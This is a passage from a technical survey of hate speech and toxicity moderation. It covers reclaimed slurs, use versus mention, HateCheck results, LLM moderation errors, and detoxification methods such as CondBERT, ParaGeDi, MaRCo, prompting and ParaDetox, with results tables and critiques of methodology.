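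In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of three communities whether a moderation system should report each of 300 posts as hate speech. The posts contained the n-word, the f-word (here a slur against gay men) or the b-word. Raters answered first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then supposing that the author did not. The researchers compared the share of "yes" answers with Perspective's identity-attack score. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when raters imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. In effect, Perspective scored every post as if an outsider had written it. For the b-word alone, the gap was slightly smaller when raters imagined an author from the group.

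Raters from the same community also disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha was no higher than 0.33 on any question, and it was −0.025, no better than chance, on whether a post used the n-word in a reclaimed way. One rater recognised a reference to Beyoncé in a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment", while another found the tweet nonsensical.

The study had only six or nine raters per slur, recruited through organisations for AI researchers, so the exact figures may not hold for the wider communities. Comparisons between raters inside and outside a group, such as the one Suvarna and colleagues built into ModelCitizens, still call for caution, because the average answer from insiders can hide as much disagreement as the average from everyone.

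People also repeat offensive words to object to them. Philosophers distinguish between using a word, as in "Bananas have a peel", and mentioning it, as in "'Bananas' has seven letters". Similarly, a commenter might tell a critic that people come to believe feminism is "a divisive force for society" by reading only its detractors. The commenter is mentioning the claim without making it, a difference that a classifier reacting to the phrase will miss. Yu and colleagues' counter-hate label covers such replies.

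*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng et al., 2024) tested classifiers on replies written by experts to counter hateful statements. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies, and GPT-4 wrongly labelled 8.9% as hate speech. GPT-4 made errors on 28.6% of replies with quotation marks and 7.2% of those without, but the first figure appears to represent only two replies out of seven. A larger comparison, which also included replies to misinformation, supports a link between mistaking mention for use and wrongly flagging replies. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had made that mistake and 4.5% of the others.

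### Reading a failure in HateCheck

Functional tests show which of these errors a classifier makes, unlike an overall accuracy score, because each test contains short examples of a single phenomenon. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides 29 such tests for hate speech, based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 staff members of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences and eleven contain harmless ones that resemble them.

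Most sentences come from templates such as "I hate [group]", which the researchers filled with seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers removed unclear cases, leaving 3,728 sentences.

The tests are most informative in pairs. The table shows how often Perspective's identity-attack score passed 50% on five pairs in December 2020.

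| What the pair tests | Hateful sentences flagged | Harmless contrast | Harmless sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 100% | Swearing at nobody | 2% |
| Feelings about a group | 98.6% | "I love [group]" | 46.0% |
| Calling a group scum | 98.6% | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 84.4% |
| Negation | 96.4% | "No [group] deserves to die" | 96.2% |
| Slurs | 66.0% | Reclaimed slurs | 71.6% |

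The first row shows that Perspective could distinguish swearing at a group from ordinary swearing. The third row shows that it flagged most sentences that quoted hate to condemn it, so its output depended mostly on the hateful phrase and little on the surrounding words.

In the last row, Perspective flagged reclaimed slurs even more often than hateful ones. However, the two tests don't use exactly the same slurs, and the result depended largely on the word. Perspective wrongly flagged all 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word and all 32 reclaimed uses of two forms of the f-word, but only four of 15 reclaimed uses of the b-word.

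A high score on harmless sentences can be misleading on its own. SiftNinja, a commercial classifier, seldom flagged anything, so it passed every neutral sentence about a group, such as "I live with two [group]", but caught only 7.9% of sentences like "I hate [group]".

A failure also doesn't show what caused it, although comparing models can help. Röttger and colleagues trained the same BERT model on two datasets. One version correctly classified 71% of the template sentences about disabled people and the other 37%, which suggests that the training data caused the difference.

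Passing *HateCheck* is weaker evidence than failing it, because its sentences are short and have no conversation around them, so a model that handles them may still fail on real posts. Its labels also mark hate speech, not toxicity, so a toxicity classifier isn't wrong to flag "You make me sick", which *HateCheck* labels as not hateful. *HateCheck* covers only English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends it to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

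### What newer systems still get wrong

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services still often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services flagged too much counter speech and too many reclaimed slurs, and missed hate expressed in coded language.

Recent LLMs do far better on HateCheck than Perspective did in 2020. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) ran the test on four models from Chinese developers in September 2026. Their balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful sentences and on harmless ones, was between 0.953 and 0.966. Perspective's results work out at 0.69. Perspective wrongly flagged 52% of the harmless sentences, while a balanced accuracy of 0.953 means that a model wrongly flagged at most about 9%.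 Some of the improvement may come from the models having seen the test during training, since it has been public for years.

Models still make the opposite error of missing hate against women. Hy4 Preview missed about 10% of the hateful sentences about women (32 sentences), but under 2% of the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 percentage points for DeepSeek Flash and less than 2 points for the other two models.

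The models' explanations suggest why. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Either reading is defensible, but the same one should apply to both groups. Hy4 made this kind of distinction in 22 of the 30 templates that Wang and Song compared. An LLM's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the inconsistent labels are an error either way.

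Wang and Song then added *HateCheck*'s definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, yet Hy4's gap for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The list includes national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. For some of the new misses, Hy4's stated reason was that the definition didn't mention immigrants. A moderator who writes a list of protected groups into a prompt may therefore weaken the protection of any group left out.

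Classifiers now make fewer errors on sentences that quote hate to condemn it, but they still make some. Of the 173 such sentences in *HateCheck*, Perspective misclassified 146 in 2020 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash misclassified 27 in 2026. Some models also still flag reclaimed slurs as hateful. These slurs accounted for eight of GLM-5.3-Flash's 13 false positives on sentences about Black people.

Reclaimed slurs in real posts often lack the clear labels they have in *HateCheck*. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general LLMs and four moderation systems on the 300 posts that community members had rated. Cohen's kappa between the systems and the raters' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Most of the models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are old by late 2026.

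Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. Their figures support this only weakly, because the raters also agreed least on the n-word. The raters' alpha there was −0.025, so the majority label for a post is close to random, and even a system that understood the community's views perfectly couldn't match it reliably. The systems' agreement was highest on the b-word, where the raters agreed most.

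### Telling the model who is speaking

The meaning of a slur can depend on the speaker, so one remedy is to describe the speaker in the prompt. Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use and an explicit in-group framing. F1 for detecting reclaimed use rose for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat.

The gains are less impressive than they look. About 59% of the posts used reclaimed language, so labelling every post "reclaimed" would give a precision of 0.59, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.74. The F1 of ShieldGemma, a moderation model, rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when its policy stated that reclaimed language was not a violation, which is still below that baseline. The average violation probability it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests that the policy helped the model distinguish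 the two somewhat, but part of the gain came from flagging fewer posts of both kinds.

Stating an identity can also change a model's behaviour for no good reason. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the Republican prefix doubled GPT-3.5 Turbo's false alarms. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open-weight chatbots to complete sentences on sensitive topics. The chatbots refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but almost never when the request was in African American English. A moderation prompt that names the author's race could trigger similar caution, although refusing a request isn't the same as labelling a comment toxic.

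Another approach is to infer the speaker's identity. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to estimate whether an author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community and fed what it had learned into a detector of reclaimed slurs. On Italian and Spanish texts, the detector's performance was statistically comparable to that of a model without this step.

Prompts have worked better for quoted hate. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt that explained the difference between use and mention, included examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The share of counter speech labelled hateful fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate detected fell only from 80% to 78%. The paper's percentages suggest that the number of counter speech errors fell from 23 to four, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Prompting probably works better here because a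 reply that quotes a claim in order to reject it usually shows this in its wording, while a reclaimed slur may look exactly like an insult.

### When nobody knows who is speaking

Hartmann and colleagues want Perspective's successors to accept information about the speaker, the target and the conversation. The main objection is that platforms seldom have reliable information about the speaker. Most accounts don't state their owner's race or sexuality, and a harasser can falsely claim to belong to a group. Gligorić and colleagues note that people can similarly use quotation to disguise what they mean.

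Collecting the information is risky even when it is accurate. Hartmann and colleagues concede that their proposal would increase the personal data held about people who are often least able to bear the consequences of a leak. A list of users who are gay or belong to a religious minority could do far more harm than a wrongly flagged comment. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that a tool should at least report when it lacks context, instead of scoring the comment anyway.

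Community rules avoid the need to identify anyone. A forum for drag performers could allow reclaimed slurs in friendly conversation and ban them in attacks, and its moderators could put this rule in a model's prompt. An outsider could abuse the rule, but moderators can judge how that person treats others without asking who they are. Deciding on the rule is harder, since members disagree about reclaimed words. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, when a system takes its policy from a prompt, whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition.

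User settings could handle some of this disagreement. Readers who object to a particular slur could hide posts containing it, so the platform wouldn't have to remove those posts for everyone. Settings work poorly against threats or harassment, though, because other people can still see an attack and join in after its target has hidden it.

The remaining cases need human reviewers who know the community. Kiritchenko and colleagues describe complaints from activists and journalists in the Middle East that Facebook's software had removed their accounts after misclassifying their posts as support for terrorism. Facebook acknowledged that such decisions needed a moderator with "regional and language expertise".

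A model's own confidence is an unreliable guide to which cases need human review. In Wang and Song's test, MiniMax's reported confidence was at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors, so reviewers who checked only its uncertain answers would have missed most of them. A forum could instead send reviewers any flagged comment that contains a slur, a quotation or an identity term. Reviewers would have more work, but they would be checking cases where classifiers are known to fail.

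The harm from a biased score also depends on what a site does with it. In an example from Dixon and colleagues, a classifier gives toxicity scores that are too high to comments containing the word "gay". If the site automatically removes comments above a threshold, it becomes difficult to discuss gay life there. If moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, those comments may appear sooner than others. If the site waits until the review is finished and publishes all the comments together, the bias may not affect their authors.

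## Rewriting without paired examples

A site that flags a rude comment can offer the commenter a civil version instead of deleting it. The obvious training data for a system that writes such versions is a set of parallel pairs, each a toxic text and a civil rewrite of it, but researchers knew of none when they began work on the task in 2018. Toxic and civil comments were both plentiful, but they came from different people talking about different things, so the first methods learned from two unmatched collections. Today a developer can skip the training and ask an LLM for a rewrite.

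A good rewrite of the comment "Your stupid plan will hurt renters" drops the insult and keeps the warning about renters. Ideally, it also keeps the writer's low opinion of the plan, as in "Your badly designed plan will hurt renters."

### Translating into civil language and back

Nogueira dos Santos, Melnyk and Padhi (2018), in *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, treated rudeness like a foreign language. In their system, an encoder turns a sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder uses these to write a sentence in a requested style, offensive or non-offensive. They had no correct translations to train it on, so they combined three exercises:

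1. The decoder reproduces the sentence in its original style, so "Your stupid plan will hurt renters" should come out unchanged.
2. The decoder writes the sentence in the other style, and a classifier scores whether the result is non-offensive.
3. The system translates the result back into the offensive style, and the training program penalises it for failing to recover the original.

The penalty in the third exercise is called the cycle loss:

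cycle loss = −ln P(original sentence, given its rewrite and the original style)

If the system gives the original sentence a probability of 0.5 when converting the rewrite back, the loss is 0.69. If the probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.6. This discourages the system from discarding content, because it could not recover a warning about renters from "Have a nice day".

The cycle loss is a weak safeguard, though, because it only measures how well the system can reconstruct the original sentence from its rewrite. A decoder that always replaces "stupid" with "big" can easily reverse the change, so it incurs little loss for writing "Your big plan will hurt renters". The real system often made this kind of error. It turned one obscene complaint into "what a big circus this is", which is passable, and another into "life is so big cheap to some people".

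The classifier labeled 99.6% of the rewritten tweets non-offensive, but Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues had used the same classifier to sort their training data. They also tested the model without the cycle loss and the attention mechanism, which lets the decoder refer back to individual words of the input. The share of rewrites labeled non-offensive rose to 100%, but perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, increased from 163 to 752. Such a sharp increase usually means broken sentences.

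In *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers*, Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) got more fluent rewrites by starting from T5, a Google model pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text. They split Civil Comments into sentences and kept those that a classifier found clearly toxic or clearly civil, about 90,000 toxic sentences and 5.7 million civil ones for training. They trained the model by hiding about 15% of the tokens in each sentence and having it restore the sentence from the rest and a label giving its style. Given "Your ___ plan will hurt renters" and the label "toxic", it could learn to supply "stupid". From civil sentences with similar gaps, it could learn to supply "new" or "proposed". The researchers combined this training with a cycle loss, then gave the model toxic sentences with the label "civil".

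Crowd workers rated 100 rewrites from each of several systems for civility, fluency and meaning, on scales from 1 to 5. Of the new model's rewrites, 13% scored at least 4 on all three scales, compared with 5% or 6% for the other systems. When Laugier and colleagues examined 100 of the new model's rewrites, they found invented content in 34% and related but unnecessary additions in 17%.

Some rewrites also reversed the writer's opinion. In one, the "most idiotic" post the writer had ever read became the "most important". Laugier and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which toxic comments tend to be negative, so the model learns to make a comment positive as well as civil. Such a model might turn the example into "Your great plan will help renters". The cycle loss doesn't prevent this, since a model can learn to turn "great" back into "stupid" and "help" back into "hurt".

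### Replacing only the rude words

A system that edits single words has less opportunity to invent content. *Towards A Friendly Online Community* (Tran, Zhang and Soleymani, 2020) describes a pipeline that retrieves, generates and edits text while restricting which words it can use. Human raters preferred its results to those of earlier style-transfer models.

*Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (Dale, Voronov and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simpler editing method called CondBERT. A classifier first gives each word a toxicity weight based on how often it occurs in toxic and civil text. In the example, only "stupid" has a high weight, so CondBERT marks it for replacement. BERT, which was trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides, then suggests candidates such as "foolish", "new" and "bad". CondBERT penalises toxic candidates and ranks those closer in meaning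 to the original word higher. It might reject "foolish" as rude and "new" as unrelated, leaving "Your bad plan will hurt renters". The method can also fill a gap with several words, such as "badly designed".

CondBERT leaves most of the sentence unchanged, so the warning about renters should remain. But it has nothing to replace in "I'd expect a plan like this from someone like you", because no single word is offensive.

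### Steering a paraphraser word by word

The second method from Dale and colleagues, ParaGeDi, rewrites the whole sentence. A paraphrasing model restates the text one word at a time, and a smaller language model steers it towards civil words. The smaller model can write in either style, so it gives two probabilities for each possible next word, one for civil text and one for toxic text. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that the text will be civil if it continues with that word. If both styles are equally common and the text so far fits both equally well, the rule is:

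P(civil, given the word) = P(word in civil text) ÷ [P(word in civil text) + P(word in toxic text)]

The system then combines this with the paraphraser's own preference:

new probability ∝ paraphraser's probability × P(civil, given the word)^w

The exponent w sets the strength of the steering, and ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to sum to 1. Suppose the paraphraser has written "Your" and is choosing among three options for the next word. The probabilities in this table are invented.

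| Next word | Paraphraser | In civil text | In toxic text | P(civil) | New probability, w = 1 | New probability, w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.10 | under 0.01 |
| bad | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| new | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

For "stupid" with w = 1, the product is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. The products for the other two words are 0.18 and 0.09, so the total is 0.30 and the new probability of "stupid" is 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.10. The paraphraser gave "stupid" the highest probability, but "bad" is now the most likely word.

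With w = 4, the most likely word is "new". "Your new plan" is more civil than "Your bad plan", but it no longer criticises the plan. Strong steering can therefore remove an opinion along with an insult, because the smaller model captures which words are typical of civil text but not what the writer meant. The paraphraser is supposed to preserve the meaning, but it can also change inoffensive words, such as "renters" to "homeowners".

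### Comparing a civil model with a toxic one

CondBERT weights words without considering their context, so it can't identify words that are offensive only in certain sentences. In *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022) look for such words using two copies of BART, a model trained to restore corrupted text. They fine-tuned one copy on a million non-toxic comments and the other on 100,000 toxic ones.

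MaRCo hides each word of the sentence in turn and has both copies predict it. It then measures the distance between their predictions:

distance = ½ KL(civil‖toxic) + ½ KL(toxic‖civil)

KL(A‖B) is the sum, over all possible words, of A's probability × ln(A's probability ÷ B's probability). The distance is 0 when the two copies agree. If only two words were possible, and the civil copy gave "stupid" 10% and "new" 90% while the toxic copy did the reverse, the distance would be 1.76. The paper calls this distance the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is a different measure, but the formula still captures disagreement between the copies.

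MaRCo masks every word whose distance is more than 1.2 times the sentence's average. Because the threshold is relative, even a polite sentence will usually have some words masked, and the next step has to restore them. In that step, MaRCo writes the sentence again and scores each possible next word:

score = base score + α₁ × civil score − α₂ × toxic score

The base score comes from an ordinary copy of BART that reads the original sentence and tends to reproduce it. The civil and toxic copies read the masked version. The base model's choice normally stands unless these two copies score the words differently, which can shift the choice towards another word.

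In terms of probabilities, this means multiplying each word's probability by the civil copy's probability and dividing by the toxic copy's, each raised to the power of its weight. With both weights at 1, the numbers in the table above would give "new" 65%, "bad" 33% and "stupid" 2%. In ParaGeDi with w = 1, the steering factor can't exceed 1. MaRCo's ratio has no upper limit, so it can strongly favour a word that is rare in toxic text.

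Hallinan and colleagues tested MaRCo on three sets of offensive sentences. These results are for the largest, a set of 2,011 hateful sentences written to fool classifiers. Toxicity is Perspective's score, and similarity is BERTScore, which compares the sentences' word vectors.

| | Toxicity | Similarity to original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.578 | | 220 |
| CondBERT | 0.293 | 0.950 | 200 |
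| ParaGeDi | 0.323 | 0.912 | 240 |
| MaRCo | 0.277 | 0.936 | 129 |

Across all three sets, crowd workers comparing pairs of rewrites chose MaRCo's as the less toxic 2.2 times as often as CondBERT's and 1.9 times as often as ParaGeDi's. MaRCo's rewrites had much lower perplexity but were not much more grammatical. Workers marked 9.3% of them as ungrammatical, compared with 9.7% for CondBERT and 11.7% for ParaGeDi.

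The comparison also favoured MaRCo. The researchers tried at least 135 combinations of settings for MaRCo on each dataset but only two settings for CondBERT, and they switched off the ParaGeDi step that generates several rewrites and picks the best. They did not ask the workers about meaning.

MaRCo's advantage was larger on subtle toxicity. In one test sentence, nobody has "time to pick all that cotton", an allusion to slavery. MaRCo replaced "cotton" with "up", while the other two methods left it in. A word list would miss this, because "cotton" is harmless in most sentences.

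### Asking an LLM

An LLM can rewrite a comment from a plain instruction. If asked for a polite version of the example, it might return "I'm worried that your plan will hurt renters". It doesn't need a list of rude words, and it can restructure a sentence when no single replacement would work.

*GPT-DETOX* (Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj, 2024) tested detoxification by prompting GPT-3.5 Turbo. Instructions alone gave promising results. The best prompt with examples outperformed the leading trained systems on ParaDetox, a dataset of toxic sentences paired with human rewrites (described in the next section), and roughly matched them on a second dataset. A prompt with examples does use parallel pairs, but only a handful instead of thousands.

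Toxic-word lists can also help an LLM. In *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) checked each comment against a list of toxic expressions in its language and included any matches in the prompt. They tested this in 15 languages, including Arabic, Tatar and Japanese. They compared a plain instruction to detoxify the sentence with an instruction to remove the listed expressions while keeping the meaning and style similar. The joint score in the last column combines civility, preserved meaning and similarity to a human rewrite.

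| Model and prompt | Civility | Meaning kept | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with list | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, plain | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with list | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

With the list, GPT-4.1-mini's joint score rose even though its rewrites became less civil. The list seems to have made the model edit more cautiously, so its rewrites kept more of the meaning but also more of the toxicity. A site that mainly wants to remove abuse might prefer the plain prompt despite its lower joint score.

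El Attar and colleagues credit the lists with the improvement, but the prompt with the list also tells the model to preserve the meaning, which the plain prompt does not. A third prompt, with that instruction but no list, would have separated the two effects. Translation may also have made the plain prompt less effective. The researchers used Google Translate to put the prompts into each comment's language, and "detoxify" is an unusual word to translate.

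The results by language fit this explanation. GPT-4.1-mini's joint score barely changed in English, from 0.52 to 0.53, but rose from 0.35 to 0.55 in German. GPT-3.5 Turbo's joint score rose from 0.03 to 0.51 in Ukrainian, which suggests that it misinterpreted the plain prompt rather than only missing some swear words.

The lists also differ widely in length, with 141,000 entries for Russian and 133 for Hindi. Matching words against a list also doesn't show whether a word is an insult in a given sentence. In "You made me feel stupid, you clown", the insult is "clown", and an LLM told to remove "stupid" would delete the complaint.

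### Three drafts and separate critics

One way to reduce such errors is to generate several rewrites and check each before choosing one. *AMEND* (Wang, 2026) has an LLM write three drafts, each with instructions for a different role. The minimal editor replaces or removes only the rude words. The tone rewriter keeps the writer's position but states it firmly and civilly. The semantic paraphraser may restructure the whole sentence but must preserve facts, names and negations.

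The same LLM then acts as three separate critics, which score each draft for toxicity, meaning and fluency. The critics don't know which role produced a draft. AMEND discards any draft that scores below 0.72 for meaning or 0.70 for fluency, and ranks the rest by a weighted sum:

utility = 0.55 × (1 − toxicity) + 0.30 × meaning + 0.15 × fluency

For the comment about renters, the drafts and their scores might look like this:

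| Draft | Toxicity | Meaning | Fluency | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your foolish plan will hurt renters. | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| I oppose your plan because it will hurt renters. | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Your plan deserves more discussion. | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

"I oppose your plan" ranks first with or without the thresholds. If the tone rewriter had not produced it, ranking by utility alone would select "Your plan deserves more discussion", which is polite but doesn't mention renters. The meaning threshold excludes that draft, leaving the one with "foolish". AMEND Lite, the version Wang recommends, then runs the minimal editor once to try to remove any remaining rude words. If no draft passes the thresholds, AMEND accepts none of them.

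On 100 ParaDetox sentences, choosing among the three roles' drafts gave a joint score of 0.589, compared with 0.539 for the best single role. Allowing up to three rounds of drafting and criticism raised the score only to 0.595, a difference that could be due to chance. On another 100 sentences, AMEND Lite scored 0.660 and the multi-round version 0.611, a difference of 0.049 (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.079).

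Nearly all of AMEND Lite's advantage comes from removing more rude words. About 88% of its rewrites contained no word from a toxicity list, compared with 82% for the multi-round version. A rewrite with a listed word scores zero and the others average about 0.75, so six more clean rewrites per 100 add about 0.045 to the joint score. The reason AMEND Lite produced more clean rewrites is less clear. Both versions averaged barely more than one round per sentence (1.01 and 1.09), so the difference depends on a small number of sentences, and Wang did not test each change between the versions separately.

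The word list is the study's main weakness. Wang selected test sentences that contained listed harmful words, then counted a rewrite as non-toxic if it contained none. A rewrite such as "I'd expect a plan like this from someone like you" would pass, so the scores are a poor measure of implicit toxicity. The study included no human evaluation of the rewrites.

The study also used a small model, a version of Qwen with 4 billion parameters, compressed to run on an Apple computer. A stronger LLM might produce a good rewrite on the first try and gain less from having three drafts. The study did not test a single role writing three drafts, so the improvement over a single role may come from having more drafts to choose from, regardless of the instructions used to write them. AMEND Lite needs about 12 requests to the model per sentence when it runs on its own, compared with one for a plain prompt.

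### Rewriting the text that models learn from

Developers can also use rewriting to clean the text they train language models on. Deleting a toxic document removes any useful information in it, which a civil rewrite could preserve. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, tested this idea on a dataset of hate speech. They prompted a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite each text, and steered it with a smaller Qwen model they had trained on the hate speech.

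Their steering method is a form of contrastive decoding, which chooses words by comparing the predictions of two models. At each step, the system measures the distance δ between the two models' predictions and converts it into a strength between 0 and 1:

α = ln(1 + δ) ÷ [1 + ln(1 + δ)]

It then lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly compared with the base model:

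new score = base score − α × |toxic model's score|

Suppose δ is 0.5, so α is about 0.29. If "stupid" has a score of 10 in the base model and 12 in the toxic model, its new score is 10 − 0.29 × 12 ≈ 6.5. "Flawed" has a base score of 8 and isn't among the words the toxic model favours, so it keeps its score and becomes the more likely choice. Unlike MaRCo, which adjusts the score of every word, this method adjusts only a selection. α also sets the size of that selection, so at 0.29 it would include 29% of the vocabulary unless the developer set a lower limit.

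Finally, the system generates several rewrites at different levels of randomness. It scores each one for non-toxicity, using Detoxify, and for similarity to the original, then keeps the one with the highest average.

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four older language models on the rewritten texts. They had each model write 25 continuations of each prompt about social groups, and measured for what share of prompts at least one continuation was toxic according to Detoxify. The table also gives the perplexity of the continuations and their variety, measured by the number of different word pairs relative to length.

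| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 17.5 → 21.5 | 0.43 → 0.22 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 7.5 → 18.4 | 0.41 → 0.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 0.42 → 0.25 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 10.7 → 25.0 | 0.43 → 0.21 |

GPT2-XL scored 0.54 untreated, 0.42 with the best earlier methods and 0.18 with the paper's method, but the abstract reports the improvement as a fall from 0.42 to 0.18.

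Toxicity fell by a large amount, but the text also became less varied and less predictable. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, for example from 40.9% to 38.6% for LLaMA2-7B. The drop in toxicity may also be overstated, because the researchers used Detoxify both to choose the rewrites and to grade the models trained on them. If Detoxify misses some kind of abuse, the rewrites can contain it and the models can learn it without the toxicity evaluation detecting it.

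In this experiment, GPT2-XL's toxicity fell to 0.26 when it learned from rewrites made with both the prompt and contrastive decoding, but only to 0.48 when the rewrites were made with the prompt alone. Contrastive decoding made almost no difference when a model with 7 billion parameters did the rewriting, so a developer using a much larger LLM may need only the prompt.

The experiment doesn't show the effect of training a model on a rewritten corpus from the beginning, since all four models had already been trained on ordinary web text. It also doesn't compare rewriting with deletion. Rewriting could make models worse at recognising abuse, because they would rarely encounter it in training, but the tests didn't measure this. El Attar and colleagues suspect that filtered training data already causes this problem in LLMs.

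*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) describes a related method in which models rewrite toxic sentences they generated themselves and are then trained to prefer the rewrites.

### How the methods fail

An example from Hallinan and colleagues shows that the edit-based and guided methods can fail in different ways. The writer of the original sentence hates living somewhere because there are "so many black people around". MaRCo deleted "black", which left a complaint about crowds. CondBERT produced a muddled sentence about "so many other nice people". ParaGeDi wrote "I've been living here for a long time", which is fluent and civil but drops the complaint.

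| Method | Toxicity it may leave | Likely grammatical errors | Likely changes of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with a cycle loss | Insults without offensive words | The same filler word everywhere | Invented content, reversed opinions |
| CondBERT | Unfamiliar slurs, insults spread over several words | A replacement that doesn't fit | A wrong substitute for one word |
| ParaGeDi | Implied insults | Occasional awkward phrasing | Changes anywhere in the sentence |
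| MaRCo | Insults that both models find equally likely | Occasional awkward phrasing | Loss of a detail that looked toxic |
| Prompted LLM | Insults in clean language | Few | Softer or vaguer criticism |
| AMEND | Rude words, when no civil draft passes | Few, since it checks fluency | Changes that its meaning critic misses |

Removing an offensive word doesn't always remove the offence. GPT-4.1-mini turned an obscene insult into "what a terrible person you are!" El Attar and colleagues consider this rewrite acceptable, and it is non-toxic under their definition, which covers only vulgar and profane language. It would still be toxic under Jigsaw's definition. MaRCo changed advice to "talk like a white person" to "talk like a good person". Hallinan and colleagues present this as a success, but the recipient may still hear that their way of speaking is inferior.

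A change of meaning is harder to notice in a rewrite than broken grammar or a remaining insult, because "Your plan will help renters" looks like an ordinary comment to a reader who hasn't seen the original. A site that suggests rewrites should therefore show both versions to the comment's author, who knows what they meant. Nobody can check millions of rewritten training documents this way, so a developer would need an automatic test of meaning like AMEND's and human checks of a sample.

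## Collecting paired examples and training on them

A model trained on two unmatched collections of comments has no finished rewrites to learn from. It has to infer which words to remove, such as "stupid", and which content to keep, such as the warning about renters. A parallel pair shows both directly. But hardly anyone posts an insult and its polite version side by side, so researchers have to pay people to write the pairs, search for them in other data or generate them with an LLM.

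### Three tasks for crowd workers

Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, built what they believed to be the first parallel dataset for detoxification. They took 7,000 English sentences each from Jigsaw's data, Reddit and Twitter, choosing short ones (5 to 20 tokens) that a classifier rated as clearly toxic. They then gave crowd workers three tasks:

1. Rewrite the sentence so that it no longer sounds offensive but means the same. Three workers tried each sentence, and they could answer that they were unable to rewrite it.
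2. Compare a rewrite with the original and decide whether the two mean the same.
3. Read a rewrite alone and decide whether it contains offensive language or swearing.

Three to five workers answered each check. The researchers combined their answers, giving more weight to workers who tended to agree with the rest, and kept a rewrite only if the result was more than 90% certain. Workers earned money for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for a "can't rewrite" answer only if someone else agreed.

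Workers produced 20,437 accepted rewrites, covering 12,610 of the 21,000 sentences. Each sentence went to three workers, so about a third of the 63,000 attempts were accepted. In the rest, the worker answered "can't rewrite", the rewrite failed a check, or the checkers were too uncertain about it.

Workers succeeded with 71% of the Reddit sentences and 66% of the tweets, but only 44% of the Jigsaw sentences. Common swear words probably explain part of the difference. Removing or replacing one accounted for 28% of the edits to Reddit sentences and 22% of those to tweets, but only 3% of those to Jigsaw sentences, which were usually offensive for other reasons.

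The paper reports a total cost of $811.55, or between six and seven cents per rewritten sentence. Workers received two cents for rewriting five sentences, so someone who spent 20 seconds on each would have earned 72 cents an hour. Such low pay gives workers a reason to change as little as possible, and they averaged only 1.36 changes per sentence. A small edit is often all that is needed, as when a worker replaced "this moron" with "this person". But some workers removed words that were merely unpleasant, such as "dead" and "murder".

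APPDIA, the second dataset on which Pesaranghader and colleagues tested their prompts, contains almost 2,000 offensive Reddit comments with paraphrases written by sociolinguists. It is less than a sixth of the size of ParaDetox.

### What a model learns from the pairs

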